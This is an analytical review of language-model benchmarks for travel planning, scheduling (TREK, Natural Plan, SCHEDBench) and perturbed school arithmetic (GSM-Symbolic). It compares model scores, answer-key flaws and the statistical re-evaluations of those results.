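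Using real-world knowledge can hurt a model in TREK. Amazon's Nova Pro scheduled a visit to the Hagia Sophia on a trip to Istanbul, but TREK's version of the city doesn't include it, so the plan failed.

GPT-5.6, the strongest of the 15 models, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks. The median model, Kimi K2 Thinking, managed 6.6%, and Nova Pro solved none. The table gives the share of tasks on which three of the models met each requirement:

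| Requirement | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes everything the request asks for | 87.2% | 57.4% | 85.0% |
| Every booking exists in the database | 94.9% | 86.9% | 94.6% |
| Suits the type of traveller | 46.3% | 25.1% | 22.7% |
| Visits the right city, on one-city trips | 99.6% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| Visits every city, on longer trips | 90.4% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
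| Stays within budget | 94.7% | 83.7% | 91.4% |
| Judges correctly whether the trip is possible | 95.6% | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| Visits attractions during opening hours | 94.6% | 70.0% | 89.9% |
| Leaves enough time to travel between stops | 86.7% | 31.5% | 14.6% |
| **Whole plan, solvable tasks** | **46.2%** | **6.6%** | **4.9%** |

DeepSeek V3.2 came close to GPT-5.6 on most requirements but passed only 4.9% of tasks because it rarely left enough time between stops. The timing rule requires at least 45 minutes between any two events on the same day, however close their locations are. The models could look up the exact minimum for any journey with a free tool. Qwen3-Next used this tool on 95.6% of tasks but still broke the timing rule on 93.8%.

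GPT-5.6 misjudged whether the trip was possible on about 35 of the 800 tasks. Only eight of those trips were impossible, so it must have wrongly rejected, or given no usable answer for, about 27 solvable tasks. That is 5.1% of the solvable tasks. Its failure rate on the rule that bookings must exist is also 5.1%, and its failure rates on budgets and opening hours are almost the same. The same 27 tasks probably account for the failures on all three rules, in which case the plans that GPT-5.6 did submit almost never broke any of them.

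GPT-5.6 also recognised 97% of the impossible tasks and gave the right reason. In 2024, o1-preview identified only 27 of 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, though TREK's task is easier because the instructions list the three possible reasons.

Qi and colleagues ran each model once, so GPT-5.6's true score could plausibly be between 42% and 50%. They could not test Anthropic's Claude models, which were unavailable in their region, and they describe 46.2% as a lower bound on what the best models can do.

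### Needs that the traveller did not spell out

GPT-5.6 met every other requirement at least 86.7% of the time, so most of its failures come from the row on the type of traveller. The request does state the type, in words such as "for elderly travelers" or "with pets". The instructions add that each type implies needs, that the bookings must meet them and that the score depends on it. However, they don't list the facilities that count:

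| Type of traveller | Hotel needs at least one of | Attractions need at least one of |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled traveller | Accessible entrance, ramp or lift, adapted room or bathroom, Braille signs | Ramp, lift, wheelchair rental, accessible toilet |
| Couple | Bathtub or jacuzzi, scenic villa, spa | Scenic spot, sunset cruise, couples-only experience |
| Photographer | Scenic room, sunrise call, photography package | Photo spot, guided photo tour, charging station |

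The program checks the hotel and the attractions separately for each type of traveller in each city, and also checks any rental car that the type requires. A trip to three cities for two types of traveller involves at least 12 checks, and failing any one of them fails the task. A model that got each check right 94% of the time, independently, would pass all 12 only 48% of the time. GPT-5.6's score of 46.3% is therefore compatible with a much higher success rate on individual bookings.

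This is arguably a planning failure, as when a model books a hotel with no accessible features for a disabled traveller even though a suitable one was available and affordable. The search tools can filter by facility, and every result lists all its facilities. The reference answers meet all these needs within the budget.

The argument that this is a dispute about the request rests on the lists themselves. Qi and colleagues call them "our *operationalisation*" and acknowledge that their sources show that each type of traveller exists, not that these travellers need these particular facilities. Some results look wrong. The rules accept a hotel with Braille signs but no ramp for a wheelchair user, and reject a five-star hotel for a luxury traveller if it has no spa, gym, bar or premium bedding. They would also reject an ordinary room near a beautiful harbour for a photographer, who might be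 happy with it. A human travel agent would settle such questions by asking the traveller, but the instructions forbid this. The team also has no human ratings of the models' own plans, so nobody knows how often travellers would agree with the marks.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the traveller-type requirement lowers GPT-5.6's score. About 85% of TREK's tasks name a type of traveller. If the same is true of the solvable ones, about 46% of GPT-5.6's attempts failed this requirement. Of the other 54%, about 85% met all the other requirements, since 46.2% of all attempts passed everything. If the attempts that failed this requirement would otherwise have done equally well, apart from those with no usable plan, GPT-5.6 would score around 80% without it. It could not score above 86.3%, the share of its plans with workable opening hours and travel times.

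GPT-5.6's score of 46.2% therefore suggests that it often fails to match a trip to the traveller, but is only weak evidence that it can't organise one. The weaker models have both problems, since the median model broke the timing rule on more than two-thirds of tasks. A useful next experiment would put the facility lists in the prompt. If GPT-5.6's score rose sharply, that would mean its failures came mostly from wrong guesses about what each type of traveller needs. If the score barely changed, the difficulty would lie in finding and combining suitable bookings.

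*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested how well models fit a trip to the traveller. It gave models a profile of each traveller and changed the request over several turns. Language models played the traveller and rated how tiring or rushed each plan would feel. The 18 models tested tended to produce workable but exhausting trips that differed sharply from the preferences in the profile. These failures are harder to attribute to disagreements over lists of facilities, because the models could see the profile and a tiring schedule is a fault in the plan itself.

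*Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes travellers' needs harder to find by having models infer them from about 40 past clicks, saved items and bookings. GPT-4.1 met every requirement on only 0.5% of the hardest tasks. It does no hidden reasoning, and the benchmark has 32 requirements in all, so the score alone doesn't measure how often it misread what the traveller wanted.

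## Rosters, timetables and meetings in SCHEDBench and Natural Plan

Scheduling means choosing when each activity happens and which people, rooms or machines it uses. It depends less on taste than planning a holiday does, so the answers are easier to mark. Two benchmarks test it in plain English. Natural Plan (2024) covers meetings and short trips, and some models now solve most of its problems. SCHEDBench (August 2026) covers factory schedules, project plans, staff rosters and timetables, and the best of the 13 models tested produced a usable schedule only slightly more than half the time.

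### Four kinds of scheduling problem

Researchers in operations research, the study of how to run organisations efficiently, have shared standard scheduling problems since at least the 1960s. SCHEDBench uses four kinds:

- **Job shop.** Each job is a fixed series of steps, and each step needs a particular machine for a set time. A machine can handle only one step at a time.
- **Project.** Some activities must finish before others can start. Activities share workers or equipment, and they can overlap as long as they never need more than the project has. In one version, the scheduler also chooses how to do each activity, for example quickly with four workers or slowly with two.
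- **Nurse roster.** A hospital assigns nurses to shifts so that every shift has enough staff. Contracts add rules, such as a limit on how many days in a row a nurse works.
- **Course timetable.** A university assigns lectures to rooms and times so that no teacher, room or group of students has two lectures at once.

Hard constraints are requirements that a schedule must meet to be usable, and a schedule that meets them all is feasible. Rosters and timetables also have soft constraints, such as a nurse's wish to have Friday off, and breaking one adds penalty points. The aim is to finish as early as possible in a job shop or project, and to collect as few penalty points as possible in a roster or timetable.

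### A job shop with two jobs

Suppose a print shop has one printer and one cutting machine. A batch of posters needs 3 hours on the printer and then 2 on the cutter. A batch of cards needs 2 hours on the cutter and then 4 on the printer. Here are three schedules, in hours from the start:

| Step | Fast schedule | Infeasible schedule | Slow schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print posters | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
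| Cut posters | 3–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Cut cards | 0–2 | 0–2 | 5–7 |
| Print cards | 3–7 | 2–6 | 7–11 |
| **Finishing time** | **7** | **6, but impossible** | **11** |

In the fast schedule, the cards wait an hour for the printer. No schedule can finish in less than 7 hours, because the printer alone has 7 hours of work.

In the infeasible schedule, the cards start printing as soon as they leave the cutter. Each job's steps stay in the right order and the schedule appears to save an hour, but the printer would have to handle both jobs between hours 2 and 3, and a single overlap like this makes the whole schedule unusable.

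The slow schedule finishes the posters before starting the cards. Doing one job at a time is always feasible in a job shop, but it wastes a lot of machine time. Researchers measure the waste as a percentage gap, 100 × (*z* − *z*\*)/*z*\*, where *z* is the schedule's finishing time or penalty and *z*\* is the best known value. The slow schedule's gap is 100 × (11 − 7)/7, or 57%.

### Natural Plan

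Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *NATURAL PLAN*, wrote 1,000 calendar problems, 1,000 meeting problems and 1,600 trip problems. Each prompt contains all the information the model needs, including flight connections and driving times, so the searches that defeated GPT-4 Turbo in TravelPlanner are not part of the task. These examples come from the benchmark:

- **Calendar.** Gerald and Melissa need half an hour together on Monday, as early as possible. Their busy times leave 9:30 to 10:00 as the earliest slot.
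- **Meetings.** A visitor to San Francisco wants to see as many friends as possible in a day. John is free only in the morning. Joseph and Andrew are free in the late afternoon, in different places, and their time windows are too short to see both.
- **Trip.** A traveller wants 5 days in Helsinki, 5 in Barcelona and 6 in Florence, including a meeting with a friend in Florence between days 9 and 14. The trip lasts 14 days, and the only direct flights are between Helsinki and Barcelona and between Barcelona and Florence.

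Zheng and colleagues put five solved examples in each prompt. A program then extracted the days, times and places from the model's reply, and the reply passed only if they all matched the reference answer. La Malfa and colleagues later tested newer models in the same way as on PlanBench, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The first five rows come from the original study and the last three from the later one:

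| Model | Calendar | Meetings | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 19.9% | 19.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.2% | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 45.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.3% | 23.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.9% | 39.1% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 24% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9% | 85.3% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | 84.4% | 98.4% |

In 2024, all five models did poorly on large problems, solving fewer than 5% of trips with ten cities and fewer than 10% of meeting problems with more than eight friends. Asking a model to check its trip plan and correct any mistakes lowered the scores. Small models still do poorly on the benchmark. *Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026) pooled the three tasks and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite matched the reference on 31.0% of problems, GPT-4o-mini on 22.1% and Qwen3-8B on 13.8%.

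La Malfa and colleagues inspected the data and found that some calendar problems have several valid answers but only one in the key. In one example published with the benchmark, Harold is free all Monday, Patrick is busy for parts of it, and the prompt asks only for a half-hour that suits both. Patrick's calendar leaves six separate half-hour slots, but the key lists only 9:30 to 10:00, so a model that correctly proposed noon would be marked wrong.

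The meeting problems can be ambiguous too. The San Francisco visitor can see at most two of the three friends. The reference plan includes John and Joseph, but seeing John and Andrew would also reach the maximum. This may be why GPT-5-mini's marking was least consistent on meetings. When it marked GPT-5.4's answers three times, the meeting score varied by 12 points, compared with 5 for calendars and 2 for trips. The 85.3% for GPT-5.4 and 84.4% for Gemini 3 Flash are therefore indistinguishable.

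### Why GPT-5.4 scored 5% on trips

Two points of variation in the marking cannot explain a gap of 93 points between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 on trips. The likeliest cause is a counting rule that the prompt never states. The stays in Helsinki, Barcelona and Florence add up to 16 days, but the trip lasts 14. The reference plan puts the traveller in Helsinki on days 1 to 5, in Barcelona on days 5 to 9 and in Florence on days 9 to 14, so days 5 and 9 each count towards two cities. In general, if the trip lasts *T* days and visits *n* cities for *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ days, the reference answers follow the rule

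*d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ = *T* + (*n* − 1)

Anyone who counts each travel day only once will find that no plan fits and must shorten a stay or overrun the trip. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count the travel day only towards the city the traveller is leaving, so the models' dates differ from those in the answer key.

Results from the team's own system, which passes the search to a classical planner, support this explanation. Its trip score was 3.3% when GPT-5.4 translated the problems into PDDL and 98.0% when Gemini 3 Flash did. The planner was equally capable both times, so GPT-5.4 must have described most of the trips differently from the key.

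Models misapplied the counting rule in 2024 as well. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to check a plan with stays of 5, 5 and 6 days, it flagged them as exceeding 14 days and shortened two of them. GPT-4o planned an 8-day trip that ended on day 10, because it counted days 4 to 7 as a three-day stay. Zheng and colleagues examined ten of GPT-4o's failed trips and found that seven used a flight that did not exist, so miscounting was not the main cause of its low score.

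A careful solver can infer that a flight day counts toward the stays in both cities, because the stays add up to the length of the trip plus one day for each flight. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two attempts by GPT OSS 20B at an 18-day trip with stays totalling 23 days. In one, the model identified the mismatch and considered whether stays could overlap, and its plan met every constraint. In the other, it ruled out being in Bucharest and Dublin on the same day, and its plan met none.

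As on PlanBench, GPT-5.4 may have run with reasoning turned off, and so had little chance to notice that the days don't add up. But GPT-5-mini reasons by default and did no better on trips, so reasoning alone evidently isn't enough. The prompt may matter more. The five solved examples in the original test show how the rule for counting travel days works, and it is unclear whether the later study's prompts included any examples. Rerunning GPT-5.4 with one sentence about travel days added to the prompt would largely settle whether the prompt was the problem.

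The answer key may also reject valid trips. Zheng and colleagues added constraints until each trip had only one solution, but Zhang and colleagues report many cases where an exact-match test gave zero to a different itinerary that met every constraint. Such cases can't be very common among the problems Gemini 3 Flash attempted, unless GPT-5-mini was lenient or Gemini had learned the published answers in training. In any case, 5.3% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.4 can order a few cities sensibly.

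### SCHEDBench

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) takes 1,132 problems from public collections that researchers use to compare solvers, and uses a program to turn each one into English. A second program checks the model's schedule against the original problem. The collections also record the best known solutions, so SCHEDBench can measure how good a schedule is as well as whether it is feasible.

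One job shop problem is set in a film studio, where ten scenes each pass through five crew stations. Scene Franklin needs the North Sound Stage for 12 hours, then a screening room for 94, then the other three stations. The model has to give a start time for each of the 50 steps. Two scenes cannot use the same station at once, which gives 45 pairs of scenes to keep apart at each station, or 225 across all five. The order of steps within scenes adds another 40 rules. The best known schedule takes 590 hours, compared with 2,507 if the scenes were handled one at a time.

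The test used 13 models on their default settings, with one attempt per problem and no tools. The prompt required each model to write only the schedule. GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 55.9% of problems, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 29.5%. GPT-5.4 came last with 3.7%, and the average was 15.2%.

| Type | Problems | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
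| Job shops | 262 | 98.1% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| Projects, one way to do each activity | 400 | 22.0% | 12.8% | 3.5% |
| Projects, several ways to do each activity | 300 | 56.7% | 49.7% | 17.5% |
| Nurse rosters for four weeks | 69 | 63.8% | 59.4% | 63.1% |
| Nurse rosters for one week | 80 | 91.2% | 85.0% | 29.2% |
| Course timetables | 21 | 4.8% | 0% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the easy job shops and all of the medium and hard ones. The difficulty grades are misleading here because they reflect how hard it is to find the best schedule. Finding a feasible schedule is much easier, since a model can always run the jobs one at a time.

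Projects were much harder for GPT-5.5. Where each activity could be done in only one way, it solved 57% of problems with about 30 activities, 23% with about 60, and 4% with 90 or 120. Doing one activity at a time is feasible in these projects too, if the order respects the dependencies between activities. But while the text of a job shop problem lists each job's steps in order, in a project the model has to work out an order from statements about many separate pairs of activities, and one misplaced activity makes the schedule infeasible. GPT-5.5 may also have been aiming for a short schedule, as the prompt asked, and overlapped activities that needed the same workers.

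At about 30 activities, GPT-5.5 solved 31% of the projects with a choice of methods and 57% of those without. The projects with a choice look easier in the table only because they are smaller, with 10 to 30 activities.

### Changing only the order of the constraints

The print-shop problem is the same whether the prompt describes the posters or the cards first. SCHEDBench tests whether this kind of reordering affects a model's answers. Sharma and Sharma shuffled the constraints in 470 plainly worded problems, keeping every name and number the same. They then measured each answer's violation rate, which is the number of hard constraints it broke per assignment (such as a start time). A 50-step schedule that breaks five constraints has a violation rate of 0.1.

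Any rewrite might change an answer a little, so the study needed a measure of random variation. For 150 of the problems, the researchers made three different shuffles and measured how much the violation rate changed from one shuffle to another. A model counted as sensitive if moving from the original order to a shuffled one changed its rate by reliably more than that. These are the median changes, ignoring whether the rate rose or fell:

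| Model | Original order to shuffled | One shuffle to another | Beyond random variation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.116 | 0.075 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.091 | 0.048 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.045 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.062 | 0.034 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.041 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.045 | 0.062 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | No |

The results for the other six models were also unclear. Changing the theme, for example from a factory to a film studio, had no effect beyond random variation in any model. Rewording the sentences had an effect beyond random variation only in Llama 4 Maverick.

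The test probably understates how much order matters, because it uses the effect of reordering as its measure of random variation. Qwen3.5-122B's violation rate changed by 0.062 between two shuffles of the same constraints, which suggests that order affected this model too. The five models marked "yes" are those for which the original order mattered in some way beyond being one order among many.

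GPT-5.5's zero is a median, and the full results show that its violation rate didn't change at all on at least three-quarters of the problems. That is good evidence that order alone rarely matters to it. But GPT-5.5 was far from immune to wording in general. When the researchers changed the order, the names and the sentence patterns together, its feasibility on the same 470 problems fell from 84.0% to 61.5%:

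| Type | Plain wording | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|
| Job shops | 98% | 98% |
| Projects, one way to do each activity | 82% | 20% |
| Projects, several ways to do each activity | 89% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 lost 106 feasible schedules, 98 of them for projects. The plain version may have made projects easier by listing the activities in an order that already worked, as collections of such problems often do, so that a model could follow the list from top to bottom. Shuffling the statements and replacing numbered activities with names would hide that order. Rewording can also reverse a sentence, turning "A must finish before B" into "B cannot start until A has finished". SCHEDBench doesn't report feasibility scores for each change separately, so it can't show which of them caused the losses.

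### Feasible schedules can be very poor

On the 470 plainly worded problems, GPT-5.5's feasible schedules had a median gap of 4.3% from the best known solution but a mean gap of 747%. Sharma and Sharma explain that most schedules were close to the best and a few were extreme. The median shows only that half were within 4.3%. For the mean to reach 747%, the other half must have averaged nearly 1,500%. With the wording changed, the median on all 1,132 problems was 10.5% and the mean 741%.

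The mean also mixes two different kinds of gap. In a job shop, a gap of 100% means that the work takes twice as long. In a roster, it means twice as many penalty points, and if the best known roster has only ten points, a mediocre one can easily have a gap of several hundred per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5's only feasible schedules in plain wording were 45 four-week rosters, and their median penalty was about seven times the best known. The hard rules for these rosters are evidently easy to meet, since nearly every model solved about the same share, but a roster can follow them and still be one that nurses would dislike.

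Job shops and projects had large gaps too. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026), a follow-up to *SCHEDBench*, covers 300 of the job shops and projects, reworded. GPT-5.5's median gap on these was 37%. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, produced 71 feasible schedules, 52 of them for job shops, and the median one took about five times as long as the best known. Doing the jobs nearly one after another would produce gaps of this size, such as 325% in the film studio example.

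In a job shop, finishing each job before starting the next gives a feasible schedule, so GPT-5.5's 98% feasibility rate there is less impressive than it looks. Feasibility is a much harder test in large projects and course timetables, where most models can't find any workable schedule.

### Default settings and tidy wording

The default settings probably account for much of the difference between models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are dated seven weeks apart, yet GPT-5.5 solved 15 times as many problems. GPT-5.5 reasons by default and GPT-5.4 does not. Because the prompt also forbade explanations, GPT-5.4 had to write out dozens of start times without any intermediate steps. Its 3.7% is a fair measure of what a user gets from that setup, but not of what GPT-5.4 can do. In the follow-up study, it solved 0.3% of the 300 problems directly and 51.7% when it could write code for a solver, so it could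 interpret at least half of them correctly.

Sharma and Sharma left longer reasoning to future work. They do not consider this a central limitation, because the strongest models were already the least sensitive to wording. But GPT-5.5, the strongest, reasons by default, which may be why it is less sensitive to wording. Higher reasoning effort might also raise its feasibility, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Petri-net questions.

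The problems were also worded more tidily than real requests. Two people checked 100 of the generated problems against the originals and found no errors, so faulty descriptions didn't cause the models' failures. But templates produce regular sentences that include every rule and number, while a ward manager's email might leave out that two nurses can't work together. SCHEDBench doesn't test whether a model would ask about missing information or guess.

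## School arithmetic with changed details in GSM-Symbolic

In *SCHEDBench*, changing the order, names and phrasing of scheduling problems lowered GPT-5.5's success rate by more than 20 points. Nearly two years earlier, researchers at Apple had made similar changes to school arithmetic problems, based on the same idea as Mystery Blocksworld. A word problem takes the same steps whatever its names and numbers, so a model that fails when they change may be repeating solutions from its training text.

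In *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues reported that most models did worse when the numbers in a problem changed, and much worse when the problem got longer or included an irrelevant detail. They suggested that language models do not really reason. The finding about changed numbers has since turned out to be much weaker than it looked, and whether the models really reason is still hard to settle.

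### From 100 problems to 5,000

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a public collection of about 8,500 word problems that Karl Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. The problems take two to eight steps to solve and need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Because the set is so popular, its problems may have ended up in models' training data.

The Apple team took 100 of the test questions and turned each into a template, with blanks for the names and numbers and rules to keep the answer sensible, such as that it must be a whole number. A program then filled in each template 50 times. One template is about a woman who gets out toys for her nephew and has just bought a tube of bouncy balls. The reader has to work out how many balls were in it:

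| | Original | One new version |
|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 71 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 47 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 30 |
| All toys, including the balls | 62 | 238 |
| **Bouncy balls (the answer)** | **14** | **90** |

Solving either version means adding the first three numbers and subtracting the sum from the total. The 5,000 new questions make up 50 tests, each containing one version of each of the 100 problems. Every model saw eight solved examples before each question and had to work step by step.

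### Three results

These are some of the scores from the study, averaged over the 50 tests for everything except the originals:

| Model | Originals | New versions | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
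| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 GSM-Symbolic tests were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Most models also scored lower on average on these tests than on the original questions. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

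The second result is that smaller models' scores dropped further with each clause added to a problem, while o1-preview's score hardly changed. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The next version adds a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The hardest version also gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, bringing the cost to $18.

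The third result comes from GSM-NoOp, a set of questions with an added clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has:

- **Correct:** Sunday's harvest is 2 × 44 = 88, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.
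- **o1-mini and Llama 3 8B:** Both took the five small kiwis off Sunday's harvest, 88 − 5 = 83, and answered 185.

Small kiwis are still kiwis, so there is no reason to subtract them. o1-preview made a similar mistake on a problem about the current cost of a shopping list, which comes to $291. The problem included the detail that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took off the 10% and answered $261.90.

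Adding a distracting clause to the questions lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy by 67 percentage points and o1-preview's by 19. GSM-Symbolic also tested some models with eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the clause. Most of these models did no better, although a few weaker ones improved a lot.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to copy the reasoning steps in their training data.

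### How much variation to expect by chance

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR conference blog post, that the spread was unsurprising. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. Over 50 such tests, the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart. Apple observed a narrower spread, probably because models nearly always solve some questions and nearly always fail others.

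The original score also has a margin of error, because it comes from a single test of 100 questions. When Ivanova and colleagues checked each model separately, only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better.

Two of those four cases look like errors in Apple's table. It lists the same score on the new questions for the basic and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B (25.6%), and for both versions of Llama 3 8B (74.6%). Three other pairs of models have identical scores. In a later rerun, the basic Gemma 7B scored 47.7%, almost the same as its 48% on the original questions, and the basic Llama 3 8B scored 47.4%, which was worse than on the originals.

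Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the critics were using the wrong standard. They argued that a student who truly understands a problem will solve it every time, so the score should hardly vary. They accepted that the results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Their standard is reasonable for an ideal reasoner, but real students copy numbers wrongly and forget to carry digits, and the paper gives no scores for people.

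### Whether arithmetic slips explain the falls

The new numbers were often larger than the originals. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so the template can't produce the original problem, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well Phi-3.5-mini added numbers of different lengths. From this they estimated that it would get all the arithmetic in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. The 4.5-point gap is not far from the model's overall fall in accuracy of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

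Apple's own data suggest a smaller effect, at least for Gemma 2 9B. The team found that 98.9% of the calculations in the model's written solutions were right on the original questions and 98.3% on the new versions. For problems of two to eight steps, that difference would lower the score by about 1 to 4 points, but the score fell by 8.

Arithmetic errors explain even less of the drop in accuracy on longer problems. With two clauses added, Gemma got 97.1% of its calculations right but only 41.8% of its answers. Arithmetic errors at that rate would lower accuracy that far only if each problem took about 30 calculations. Gemma must often have set up the wrong calculation, which is much closer to what people mean by a reasoning error. GPT-4o and the o1 models did this far less often.

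### The 2026 re-evaluation

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the comparison between the original questions and the new versions in five steps, using 20 of the open models.

Each of the 20 models answered the 100 original questions and the 5,000 new versions, with the same prompt as in Apple's study. Nineteen models scored lower on the new versions, by about 5 points on average.

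**2. Allow for each question's difficulty.** The 50 versions of a hard question are all likely to be hard, so 5,000 answers carry much less information than 5,000 unrelated ones. The team therefore fitted this formula to each model's answers, where *p* is the chance of a correct answer:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *V* + *u*

Here *V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and *u* is a number for each template that reflects how easy that template is for the model. The number *b* measures the effect of changing the details. For Microsoft's phi-2, the odds of a correct answer on a new version were 0.23 times the odds on the original, so if the model had a 60% chance of solving the original, its chance on a new version was about 26%.

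To test whether the effect could be luck, the team redrew the 100 templates at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and refitted the formula each time to see how stable *b* was. Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change, and all 8 changes were declines.

With a 5% threshold, about one test in 20 will come out significant by chance. After a standard correction for running 20 tests, only phi-2's fall from 60% to 40% remained significant.

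The team measured the size of each question's numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The total is about 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.4 for the new version above. The new questions had larger numbers overall, though Apple had said the range did not increase significantly. When the team added this measure to the formula, 4 of the 8 drops were no longer significant.

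The fifth step is weaker evidence than it seems, because an effect can lose significance without shrinking much. On the formula's own scale, the fall shrank by about half for Phi-3.5-mini and two-fifths for one of the Mistral models, but by only about a fifth for two of the Gemma models. Number size may therefore explain little of the fall for those two Gemma models.

The third and fourth steps don't show that the other models were unaffected either. With only 100 original questions, no drop smaller than about 7 points reached significance, so the test would usually miss a real drop of 3 or 4 points. Since 19 of 20 models scored lower, there is probably a small effect across these models, although their results aren't independent, because they all answered the same questions and many are closely related.

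The team also tried other prompts on the eight models. When asked to write a short Python program for another program to run, phi-2 solved 63% of the original problems and 67% of the new versions. It could turn the new problems into the right calculations, so its large fall in accuracy seems to come from having to do the arithmetic itself. The accuracy of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral fell significantly only with the standard GSM8K prompt, and number size did not explain why. Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for these two models than patterns learned from training data, as Apple had suggested.

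The re-evaluation of Apple's study did not cover OpenAI's four models, the longer problems or the irrelevant clauses. The models it tested all date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 27 billion parameters. The re-evaluation therefore seriously weakens Apple's first result but has little bearing on the other two.

### Changed numbers in newer models

Newer models can still lose accuracy when only the numbers in a problem change. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) used a program to work out the calculation behind each problem, put in new numbers and recompute the answer. They kept the numbers small so that large-number arithmetic would not cause any failures. They tested Gemma 4 31B, GPT OSS 120B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The models' accuracy fell by 12 to 26 percentage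 points on GSM8K problems, but mostly stayed around 98% or above on two collections of shorter, more regular problems.

These drops are surprisingly large, given that GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points on Apple's hand-made templates in 2024. Part of the difference may come from the method. Barker and colleagues started from problems that a model had already solved, so ordinary slips on the second attempt add to the drop. A language model also helped rewrite the questions, and if it changed a number in one sentence but missed a related one in another, a sound answer could be marked wrong. The team filtered and audited the questions to prevent this, but longer problems give both the rewriting model and the tested model more chances to make mistakes. Reading a sample of the failed answers by hand would show which model made the errors.

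### Irrelevant details since 2024

There is no reliable figure for how well the strongest reasoning models of late 2026 do on GSM-NoOp, because Apple did not release the questions and researchers have had to write their own irrelevant clauses.

The closest attempt to repeat Apple's test is *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, which tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The team had Opus write an intentionally irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 of Apple's questions, using Apple's published examples as a guide, and 945 were usable. Across those 945, accuracy fell about as much as Apple had reported. But GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses truly irrelevant, and on those questions the models lost 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

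GPT-5.5 removed one clause in which a later review counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers, not three-pointers. A sensible reader might well change the total because of that clause, so a model that does so isn't reasoning badly. The team concluded that the large drops came from reasonable guesses about ambiguous questions.

That is probably true of many of the clauses, but the filter may have been too strict. GPT-5.5 also rejected a clause that mentioned how much the same bags weighed last season, which most readers would ignore. A clause that misleads one language model may also seem ambiguous to another, so the filter could remove the questions that the test needs. When Opus did the filtering, it kept 36% of the clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the falls were still indistinguishable from zero, although Opus was judging clauses that it had written.

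With only 117 questions, the test could miss a drop of a few points, but not a 30-point drop. It is good evidence that these models can ignore clearly irrelevant details. It is weaker evidence about details like Oliver's small kiwis, where the literal answer is clear but the wording suggests subtracting.

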